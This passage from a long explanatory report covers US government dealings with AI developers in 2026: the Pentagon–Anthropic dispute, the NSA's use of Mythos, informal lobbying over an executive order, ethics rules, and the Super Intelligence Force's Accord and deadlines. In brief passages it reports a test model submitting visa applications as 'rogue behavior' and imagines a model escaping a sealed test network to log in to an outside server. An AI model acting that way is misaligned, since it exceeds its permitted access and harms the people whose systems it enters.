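| June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An official says Mythos has found flaws in classified government systems in a joint test |
| August | The Pentagon loses in San Francisco but keeps the other designation | Lin writes that the government is still discussing work on Mythos |
| November | Michael says Anthropic is "definitely" a risk | |

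The evidence on the NSA comes mainly from news reports and anonymous officials. No public evidence shows whether the NSA kept using Mythos after the appeals court's ruling in September.

According to news reports that Lin cited in her final ruling, the budget office was setting up procedures to let agencies begin using Mythos. A White House office was therefore preparing to bring Anthropic's technology into agencies that Trump had told to stop using it.

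### How the same government could do both

The Pentagon's designations did not stop CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, from testing Anthropic's models, because CAISI can test a model without buying anything for a military system. The department could remove Claude from its employees' computers in March and still have CAISI examine Anthropic's next model.

The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to explain, because Hegseth had authority over the agency and one designation stayed in force throughout. The Pentagon was still within its phase-out period in April, which may have allowed some use. Anthropic also told the court that it had worked on securing important software at no cost to national security customers. If the NSA paid nothing for Mythos, its use may not have counted as procurement. No public document confirms either explanation.

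Lin blocked Trump's order on 26 March, which gave civilian agencies more freedom. NASA, for example, could return to Anthropic but did not have to.

Hegseth could have settled the conflict inside his department by withdrawing the designations or telling the NSA to stop using Mythos. Trump could have ordered either step, and could also have directed the budget office and the commerce secretary. Neither the national cyber director nor the National Security Council staff could lift a designation. The courts could decide whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully, but not whether the government should work with Anthropic.

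### Different mandates or no settled policy?

One reading is that each office consistently did its own job. The Pentagon needs models that will not refuse an order in combat, the NSA needs to find flaws before foreign spies do, and CAISI needs to know what new models can do. Michael drew this distinction in May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling because the model could find and repair software flaws. His answer in November, that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war, fits the same distinction.

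The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also supports this reading. If the danger is that Claude might refuse to help during an operation, the NSA takes much less risk by using a related model to search for flaws, because a refusal would delay the search but would not endanger a soldier. Michael's original memo is harder to reconcile with the NSA's work, because he warned of hidden backdoors in a product from a "hostile party". An agency that took this warning seriously would be reluctant to let Mythos examine classified systems, although it could have isolated the model first.

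The events of February and March fit better with the government having no settled policy. At one meeting, Hegseth threatened both to ban Anthropic and to compel its help. A day after Hegseth declared the company a risk, Michael wrote that a contract was very close. When asked why Hegseth had announced a ban with no legal effect, the government's lawyer said, "I don't know." These contradictions all arose within the Pentagon, so differences between departments cannot explain them.

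The two threats may have been negotiating tactics with the same aim of getting Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. That would explain them and Michael's email, but not Trump's order to agencies that had no part in the negotiations. Separate mandates also don't easily explain why the White House pushed Collin Burns out of CAISI in April, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, while it was discussing Mythos with the company.

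Judging by the dates, officials seem to have had no common policy when they cut ties with Anthropic, and to have worked out a rough division after it announced Mythos on 7 April. The Pentagon would keep Claude out of weapons and military operations, while other offices could use or test Anthropic's models for cyber defence. The administration does not appear to have published this division as a rule. A contractor that wants to use Mythos to check software it is writing for the Pentagon must therefore rely on Michael's television remarks for guidance, and could still lose the contract because of the designation.

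## How do companies and officials advise each other outside formal procedures?

Executives and officials mostly advise each other in private calls and meetings, and federal law requires little public record of either. In spring 2026 such contacts came before two policy changes. The White House opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. A month later Trump cancelled the signing of an AI testing order, reportedly after a call from a former adviser, and then signed a version with a shorter review period. Most of what the public knows about these contacts comes from anonymous officials.

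### Five channels and the records they leave

| Channel | Who usually starts it | Record | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing before a launch | The developer | Company and agency files, which rarely become public | OpenAI shows officials GPT-5.6 for about a month |
| Call to the president or a cabinet member | An executive or adviser | At most a phone log and someone's notes | David Sacks calls Trump on 21 May |
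| Meeting at the White House | Officials | A calendar entry and sometimes a short statement | Susie Wiles meets Dario Amodei on 17 April |
| Outside adviser with business interests | The president | Appointment and ethics papers if the adviser holds a government post | Sacks, until he left his White House post in March |
| Staff who change employers | The new employer | An announcement, plus financial disclosure for senior posts | Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, becomes director of CAISI |

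Pre-launch briefings are the hardest to follow from outside, because both sides have reasons to keep them quiet. A developer may brief officials to avoid surprising them, or in the hope of hearing early that they have no objection. But officials may respond by asking it to limit the release, as they did with GPT-5.6. Anthropic shared Mythos with the government as well as with its commercial partners, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

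Officials brief companies too. Kahn reports that leading developers knew what was in Trump's planned order before he was due to sign it, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they supported it.

### The meeting of 17 April 2026

On 17 April Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, also took part, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Le PDG d'Anthropic se rend à la Maison-Blanche*, which cites Politico. Axios first reported the planned meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

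Officials wanted to learn which claims about Mythos were true, one of Trump's advisers told Axios, according to Clubic. An anonymous White House official said beforehand that the administration was talking to leading laboratories about their models and software security, and that any technology the government might use would first need a period of technical evaluation. Clubic reports that both sides hoped to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from their other dealings, and that the next steps would concern other departments' access to Mythos.

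Afterwards the White House called the meeting productive and constructive, and said the participants had discussed how to work together and balance innovation with safety, according to Newsmax's *White House, Anthropic Discuss Risks of AI* (2026). When a reporter in Arizona asked Trump that day whether Anthropic had been at the White House, he said he had no idea. In February he had promised that his administration would never do business with the company again. If his answer was sincere, he didn't know that his chief of staff was negotiating that day with a company he had banned.

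Some of what followed suited Anthropic. By late April the NSA had access to Mythos Preview, and the White House budget office was reportedly preparing to let other agencies use it. The administration had wanted agencies to test their networks with the model, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. But Kahn cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic, on national security grounds, from giving more companies access. Anthropic did not announce a wider release until 2 June.

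Wiles's meeting may have caused little of this and may only reflect that officials were already changing their minds. On 26 March, a judge had blocked Trump's ban, so civilian agencies could already return to Anthropic, and a model that finds flaws in government networks gave them a reason to. Vice President JD Vance had also met Amodei the week before Wiles's meeting to discuss cybersecurity, according to Clubic.

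Anthropic had recently hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm where Wiles worked for years. Clubic suggests this may help explain how Amodei got his meeting, but offers no evidence that the firm arranged it. It also says Ballard's assignment concerned Pentagon contracts, which both sides reportedly wanted to keep separate.

Trump had dinner with Amodei on Sunday 27 September. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) notes that Amodei had called for safeguards on the industry and that Trump had rejected them. Trump had repeated his preference for speed hours before the dinner, according to *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026). Two days after the dinner, Trump and six companies signed the Accord. The timing alone does not show that the dinner affected the Accord's terms.

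### The signing that Trump cancelled

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call*, an article on the legal website Lawfare (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

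David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March. Earlier that week, Cairncross, science adviser Michael Kratsios and staff secretary Will Scharf had briefed him on the draft. He told them he could live with it but wanted a review period shorter than 90 days, according to the Washington Post's account in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*.

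Sacks began to raise objections on Wednesday night, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff. Politico reported the call, citing a senior White House official, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Wiles had told others that Sacks changed Trump's mind in a last-minute call, which surprised her and Bessent (*Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, in Mint).

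In the Post's account, Sacks argued to Trump that companies would feel they had to seek clearance even though the order called the review voluntary, and that reviews could delay small updates to existing models. Officials replied that the order covered only frontier models and did not apply to minor updates. Sacks also warned that a future administration could use the system more harshly. Officials answered that a future administration wouldn't be bound by this order anyway.

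That last answer is legally right, since any president can replace an order. But Sacks had a practical point, because an administration that inherited a working benchmark, trained staff and a habit of cooperation could set up a compulsory system much faster than one starting from nothing.

In April, Sacks had said on his podcast that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos and hacking were "more on the real side". But he objected to the proposed response, and told Trump that long reviews would hand China an advantage. Some officials argued instead that without a review, China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure.

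Who else called is less certain. The Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, wrote that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also contacted Trump in the hours before the ceremony. Musk denied this and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. According to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report in Gulf News, Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Both men run companies that build advanced models, so they had reasons to oppose the order and to avoid being seen blocking it. The White House has not published a phone log, which would settle the matter.

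Sacks's call is much better supported, although the newsrooms may have relied on the same few officials. It is harder to say whether the call decided the outcome. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that it could get in the way of America's lead over China, which is close to what Sacks had argued. But a source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have been looking for a reason not to sign.

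### How the review period shrank

After the cancellation, Wiles worked with Bessent and Cairncross to revive the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped them, telling officials that the companies' models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the following weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day period.

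OpenAI's Chris Lehane broadly supported the May draft, according to The Decoder, while other companies lobbied to cut the period from 90 days to 14. A senior White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the voluntary review, according to The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a company could agree to the review and still ask for better terms.

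Sacks probably deserves less credit for the final text than a source gave him in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The source said he had secured the 30-day limit, the voluntary approach and a guarantee that only advanced models would be covered. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing.

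But the review was already voluntary in the May draft, which also contained the licensing clause in almost the same words. If Sacks won those points, he did so before the cancellation. WIRED's sources said that aides made few substantive changes apart from shortening the period. Several companies had asked for a shorter period too, and the law firm writing on Mondaq describes 30 days as a compromise between factions in the administration.

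Sacks praised the order in a public post on the day it was signed. He said the order expressly forbade new licensing, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative site NewsBusters. He had made his earlier objections in private.

### Temporary officials and ethics waivers

Sacks worked at the White House as a special government employee, a category that lets outsiders serve for up to 130 days in any 365. They can keep a private job and be paid privately while they serve. Sacks remained a general partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

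In September 2025 seven Democrats in Congress and the independent senator Bernie Sanders asked Sacks how many days he had worked as a special government employee. In their letter, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), they calculated that he would have passed the legal limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House said it counted only the days he worked. That is the correct method under the law if it includes every day on which he did more than trivial work, but the public could not check the count. Sacks left in March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had run out, according to a Reuters report by Bose.

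Section 208 of Title 18, a criminal law, still bars temporary officials from taking part in government matters that affect their own finances. The White House can waive it if, for example, it finds that an official's investments are too small to affect his work. In March 2025 the White House counsel gave Sacks a waiver for general policy on digital assets, according to The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*.

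Sacks also had a waiver for AI. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI, according to the NPR report *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, carried by The Public's Radio. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, compared the waivers to "a presidential pardon in advance" and said they lacked objective analysis.

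Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in investments at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflicts. Selling his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI reduced his conflict, because those companies have an interest in AI policy. But he still needed a waiver, which an official with no conflict would not need. The 400 remaining companies could gain or lose from the rules he helped write, although many of them probably use AI rather than build frontier models.

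His position in May 2026 was less clear. News reports at the time described him as a former adviser, a current adviser or both. He had become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose outside members advise the president part-time. Section 208 could apply if he called Trump as a government adviser, but not if he called as a private investor, in which case he was free to argue for whatever helped his portfolio. His stated reasons concerned innovation and China, and nobody has shown that a particular investment influenced him.

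### Why private advice leaves so little on the public record

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups with outside members that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. Such a committee needs a charter and a fairly balanced membership. It must announce its meetings, normally open them to the public, and keep minutes.

The act does not cover one-to-one advice because there is no group. In 1993, in a case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the act covers people who give advice as a group, not as a collection of individuals. Sacks's call therefore needed no notice or minutes, and neither did the April meeting, where Amodei spoke for his own company. Officials could even meet ten executives together without the act applying, if they asked each for a personal opinion rather than a joint recommendation.

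The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies and lobbying firms to report their paid lobbying every quarter, including the issues they worked on, the agencies they contacted and roughly how much they spent or were paid. They don't have to name the officials or describe the conversations. A person counts as a lobbyist only if he makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of his time for that client on lobbying over three months. Lobbyists at Ballard Partners would easily meet that test. The Act would not count a chief executive who phones the president twice a year as a lobbyist, and an investor giving his own opinion has no client to register.

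Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the president's official papers belong to the government and he must document his decisions adequately, but nobody has to record a phone call. The public can start requesting the papers five years after he leaves office, which would be 2034 for Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. He can keep confidential advice closed until 2041.

Departments are more open than the White House. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a journalist can request Bessent's calendar from the Treasury now, though the department may black out internal discussions and trade secrets. The Wiles meeting would be much harder to trace through White House files than through Treasury files.

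### The president's science and technology council

PCAST is an advisory committee under the 1972 act. Trump re-established it in January 2025 with up to 24 members, most from outside government, according to FedScoop's *Trump re-establishes PCAST, says it will pursue science without ‘ideological agendas’*. Sacks and Kratsios co-lead it.

The council planned to meet on 6 November 2026 to advise Trump's new task force on AI. The administration postponed the meeting, according to CNA's *Trump administration delays meeting of high-profile tech panel*. The Energy Department's website listed 13 November as the new date, but the department then withdrew that date by email, according to the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews' *黃仁勳捲中國女間諜疑雲！川普科技顧問會議突喊卡 白宮未說原因*. The White House did not explain the postponement.

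Even so, outsiders learned from official sources when the meeting was, what it was about and who its co-chairs were, but they learned of Sacks's call in May only because officials leaked it. Journalists also know to ask why when a formal meeting doesn't take place.

The council does less to widen access. Its members include Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AMD's Lisa Su, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to CNA. All of them have large interests in AI or the chips it runs on. The 1972 act requires balanced membership but sets no quota for academics, safety researchers or customers. Zuckerberg and Sacks can still call the president, which may reach him faster than a committee report.

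### People who change sides

AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to test their models, so the government often has to recruit people who have worked for the companies it is checking. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once worked at OpenAI, and Collin Burns, who directed CAISI for four days, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Under federal ethics rules, a new official should generally stay out of matters that directly involve a former employer for a year after leaving it, unless the agency gives permission. So Burns could have left Anthropic's tests to a deputy. CAISI would then have lost its director's judgement on one of the most important developers, but the White House reportedly removed him altogether.

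The rule does not remove every source of bias. A researcher may keep friends at a former employer or hope to return there. He may also be unusually strict with that employer because he knows where its methods are weak.

Michael LoSapio's nomination to lead the cybersecurity agency CISA raises similar questions because he came from Palantir, which sells software to federal agencies. Democrats have accused the administration of being too deferential to technology companies at times, according to the Journal's article in Hindustan Times.

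Former officials can still share what they know by publishing their views, although many senior ones are barred from lobbying their old office on someone else's behalf for a year after they leave. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier proposed in Lawfare that the government get time to "kick the tires" of new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the May draft resembled this idea, though its drafters may have reached it independently. Because the proposal was published, anyone could read it and argue with it.

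### Speed, expertise and secrecy against open access

Informal contact is fast. Wiles met Amodei ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and aides revived the order within twelve days of its cancellation. But because informal contact is so fast, one adviser was also able to help undo months of negotiation in a morning.

Companies also have information that officials need. Anthropic's staff had worked with Mythos longer than anyone else, so it made sense to ask Amodei what the model could do. But he was also promoting it, and some industry experts suspected that Anthropic's warnings were marketing. Officials needed an independent test to know how far to believe the company. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to resolve that doubt when it tested the model itself and found it a "step up" from earlier ones.

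Confidentiality matters because details of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. Mythos had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software by early June, according to Anthropic's count, reported in Business Standard. A company could not safely discuss many of them in public. But the 1972 act already lets committees close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets, provided they announce the meeting and give the grounds for closing it. Officials could therefore protect the details and still tell the public that they had met a company and what the meeting was about.

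Access is unequal. In the week of the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters published a letter asking Trump to require tests of powerful models before release. They did not get the requirement, and even the voluntary order went unsigned that week. A poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The institute campaigns on AI risks, so its poll warrants some caution, but the result suggests that Sacks's view was not the default among Trump's voters.

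The government also treated developers differently. Kahn writes that in May it was scrutinising the expansion of access to Mythos more closely than OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5, although the two models had proved almost equally capable in British tests. OpenAI may have had better relations with officials, or Mythos may have drawn more attention because it came first. No official has explained the difference.

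Even sensible decisions are hard to judge when officials don't publish their reasons. For example, the administration has not published a reason for choosing 30 days over 14 or 90. If officials based the number on an estimate of how long a useful test takes, outsiders could compare that estimate with what testers find. If they chose it because the industry would accept it, Congress might want to revisit the number.

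Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that companies suffer from this too, because a business that cannot tell how the government will treat a new model may hesitate to use it. They acknowledged that a 90-day review would have had real drawbacks, but warned on 26 May that without a settled process the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach. Seventeen days later, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models after a few hours of calls. Trump had by then signed the order they wanted, but its testing framework did not exist yet, so the episode cannot show whether a working process would have prevented the restriction.

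## What did the Super Intelligence Force change?

In autumn 2026 the White House made its dealings with AI companies more formal. On 29 September six companies signed the Accord, a one-page pledge on safety controls, and five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Neither created a legal duty, but the task force put the director of national intelligence at the head of AI policy, told companies to report when their models misbehave, and got them to set dates for promises that had none.

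### The Accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House listed as SpaceX in December) signed the Accord with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft has an agreement that lets CAISI test its models, but Meta and Nvidia are not among the five companies known to have one. So signing the Accord is a poor indicator of whether the government tests a company's models.

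The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, which has four "layers of controls and audits". Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. A committee of independent directors receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

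If a developer gives a model a programming task on a sealed test network, and the model escapes and logs in to a stranger's server, the controls should raise an alarm. The internal team should find out whether the alarm came in time and repair whatever failed. The auditor should later examine the event without relying on the team's account, so the directors can compare the two versions.

The Accord covers more risks than the June order. It also applies from training onwards, whereas the order's testing framework deals with models that are nearly ready for release.

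The design resembles how large American companies check their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to report on their internal controls and to have independent directors oversee an outside auditor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve as a model for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

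But financial auditors work to published standards, and a public board inspects their work. The Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies promise only to meet regularly and develop standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules are weak.

Stan reports that Trump has called the Accord "morally binding". The Accord has no penalties and had no timetable when the companies signed it. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but do not say what would make that necessary.

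### The task force's charter and members

Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August, chairs the task force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the civil service.

Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and deputy chief of staff Richard Walters, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, first Susie Wiles and now Stephen Miller.

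Trump said the task force would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The White House gave few other details at the launch, so most public information about the charter comes from press reports.

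By those accounts, the task force will study AI risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. It will also review how companies tell the government about hacks and breaches, and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing law. Officials told the Journal that the government would still rely mainly on industry to manage risk.

The charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. The task force could recommend this requirement and still leave most other safety decisions to companies. To impose it, Trump could ask Congress for a law or try to use the Defense Production Act.

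The task force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for its report to Trump, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027. Besides risks, the report will cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The task force may continue after that date or pass its functions to an agency.

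At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a separate risk report from the president's science and technology council, PCAST. Gold lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies both signed the Accord. Both men know the technology well, but they would be helping to assess how accountable their own companies should be.

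David Sacks, who co-leads PCAST, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are external participants in the task force. The word "participant" may matter legally. A group made up entirely of federal officials is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets rules on open meetings and minutes. In 2005 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that a group keeps this exemption when outsiders take part, if they have no vote or veto. The task force can therefore probably hear from Sacks and Rice in private, as long as only officials make the decisions.

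Some Democrats doubt that a task force can achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public relations exercise, according to Hindustan Times.

### The powers of the task force and its members

Stan says the task force has no statutory authority and no budget. It can call meetings, ask for information and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a company or delay a model. Several members can pressure companies through their own agencies.

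| Member | Main post | Powers over AI companies through that post |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | None directly; supplies intelligence and advises companies on security |
| Andrew Ferguson, vice chair | FTC chairman | The FTC can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Negotiates with suppliers and advises on whether to exclude them |
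| Scott Kupor, vice chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | None |
| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary | Pentagon contracts and supply-chain-risk designations |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Sanctions; a joint role in the voluntary testing framework |
| JD Vance | Vice president | None |

Kupor's post is more useful for strengthening the government than for restraining companies. CAISI and CISA are both understaffed, so making it easier to hire technical specialists could improve safety more than holding more meetings.

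The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, holds the power that was used to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. To restrict a model in the same way, the task force would have to persuade him or ask Trump to instruct him.

Trump could also delegate some presidential powers to Clayton, as he could to a national cyber director, but not to the task force itself. Press accounts of the charter mention no such delegation.

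### The instruction to report incidents

The task force took its first action before its first official meeting. By 13 October, it was telling companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by their products, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A State Department spokesman said the cause was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Gold called the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

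The four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". In the statement Stan quotes, they do not say how many hours or days count as a delay, or what would happen to a company that stayed silent. The charter's question about a legal duty to report suggests officials did not think one clearly existed. The warning therefore carried weight because of the leaders' own powers, since Ferguson's agency can investigate a company and Michael's department can stop buying from it.

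Michael is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Pentagon can protect classified details, and the NSA, a Pentagon agency, can judge how dangerous a flaw is.

The choice of Michael is awkward for Anthropic because he wrote the memo behind one of the Pentagon's designations of the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic would be reporting its failures to him while fighting his department in court. If he or Hegseth used a report as further evidence against the company, other developers would learn to report as little as possible.

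Commerce imposed the June restriction on the same day that officials contacted Anthropic about a jailbreak, which gave companies another reason for caution. A developer that finds a similar flaw now has to weigh the task force's warning against the chance that reporting the flaw will get its product shut down.

The system would work better if officials published what companies must report and what the government may do with the information. Users constantly try to get around safeguards, so a rule that required companies to report every attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. Reports could also include what American users typed, which raises privacy questions because the task force's chair runs the intelligence agencies.

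### Commerce and the national cyber director

Commerce has no visible role in the task force's leadership. Press accounts of the charter do not name Lutnick or anyone else from his department, though they do not list every member. Hindustan Times names the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the FTC among the agencies the task force will work with. Commerce may be taking part without publicity, but it received none of the known assignments. The reporting system went to Michael and the risk report to PCAST, even though Commerce's CAISI has experience with testing.

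The June order began a shift away from Commerce, and the task force extends it to biology and to models that escape their developers' control, which the order did not cover. It is unclear whether CAISI's findings reach the task force, although the administration reportedly asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

The national cyber director initially had a larger role. According to Stan, Sean Cairncross, who then held the post, was to lead a working group on the Accord with Clayton. Clayton became acting director after Cairncross left, so he holds both leadership positions in the working group unless someone else has taken one over.

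### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force's job is to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud".

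Blanche said the unit would help his department work with Clayton and keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". He also said American innovators would continue to drive its development. His wording suggests he sees AI developers mainly as potential victims. A typical case might be a foreign spy stealing a model's weights, or a gang using a model to impersonate bank customers.

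Prosecutors can obtain search warrants and seek prison sentences, which are stronger powers than Clayton's task force gives its members. They already had those powers, and the June order had already told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The new unit adds staff who specialise in such cases and gives them a direct link to Clayton. The mention of corporate fraud could also cover a developer that lied about its safeguards, though Blanche gave no sign he had such a case in mind.

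### The deadlines set on 3 December

On 3 December members of Clayton's task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord. The table is based on the White House statement as reported in CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies should do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
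| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "will aim to" |

Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That is fair, because the Accord alone gave journalists and members of Congress nothing to check, and now they can ask why if a company misses a date it has accepted.

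The companies are to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in January may at first have little to audit against. The standards are also internal, and CNA reports no requirement that the six companies adopt the same ones. One company might treat any unplanned connection to an outside server as a failure, while another counts only successful break-ins.

The commitment on board committees is the weakest, because a company that "will aim to" hold a meeting can postpone it without breaking its word. The companies are to announce a process for their controls, but CNA mentions no promise to name the auditors or publish their findings.

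The task force's report is due 12 days after the January deadline, so Clayton could tell Trump which companies had done what they promised. That would be useful evidence on whether voluntary controls are enough, although it would show only that the controls existed, not that they worked.

### Clayton's three posts

Clayton now runs the intelligence agencies, chairs the task force and is acting national cyber director. As director of national intelligence, he usually deals with foreign threats. His AI role also puts him in charge of domestic technology and economic policy discussions (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, October 2026).

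The June dispute over Anthropic's models shows why a single coordinator could help. The government had reportedly approved the launch of Fable 5 three days before officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw it. With one official responsible, a developer could ask that person before a launch whether any part of the government objected, and the NSA's findings could reach the White House and Commerce at the same time. Having the same person serve as cyber director and task force chair also removes a possible rivalry between the two posts, which could otherwise give a company conflicting advice.

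The benefit is limited because Clayton cannot give orders to Lutnick or Hegseth, who hold the powers that have hurt Anthropic most. If either disagreed with him, Trump or Miller would still have to settle the dispute.

Trump loses a separate adviser on cybersecurity, which is a drawback because the director of national intelligence has other interests to protect. When an AI model finds a flaw in widely used software, an intelligence agency may want to keep it secret and use it against foreign targets. A cyber director would normally argue for repairing it. Models such as Mythos find thousands of flaws, so this choice will come up more often, and for now Clayton would present both sides to Trump. No public evidence shows that he has neglected the case for repairs.

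Official reassurances raise a similar problem. On 3 December the task force and the Accord's signatories repeated the previous day's joint assessment by the cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA that recent AI discoveries posed no immediate, widespread threat to cryptography. The two statements were not fully independent, because Clayton was acting head of one of the three offices, oversaw the NSA's intelligence work and chaired the task force.

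The assessment may well be right, but outsiders still had reason to want a second opinion because, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, the government and eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, were urging a rapid move to stronger encryption. The two messages are compatible, since a threat can be serious enough to justify quick preparation without being immediate. But a reader who saw only the reassurance might put the work off.

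Clayton's time is limited too. The intelligence community has 18 members, and the task force must finish its report by February. Staff will do much of the work in all three jobs, but only he can resolve a disagreement among them.

The combination may last more than 210 days. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally limits acting service to that period, but lets it continue while a nomination is before the Senate and starts a new period if the nomination fails. Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, can provide some of the missing independence as a senior adviser in the office, but she has no authority to overrule Clayton.

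Of the three posts, it is easiest to justify one person both chairing the task force and running the intelligence agencies. A chair brings departments together, and intelligence on foreign hackers helps with that. The cyber director's advice is valuable partly because it comes from someone who does not run an intelligence agency, so a quick, permanent appointment would help most in that post.

### Ferguson's investigation

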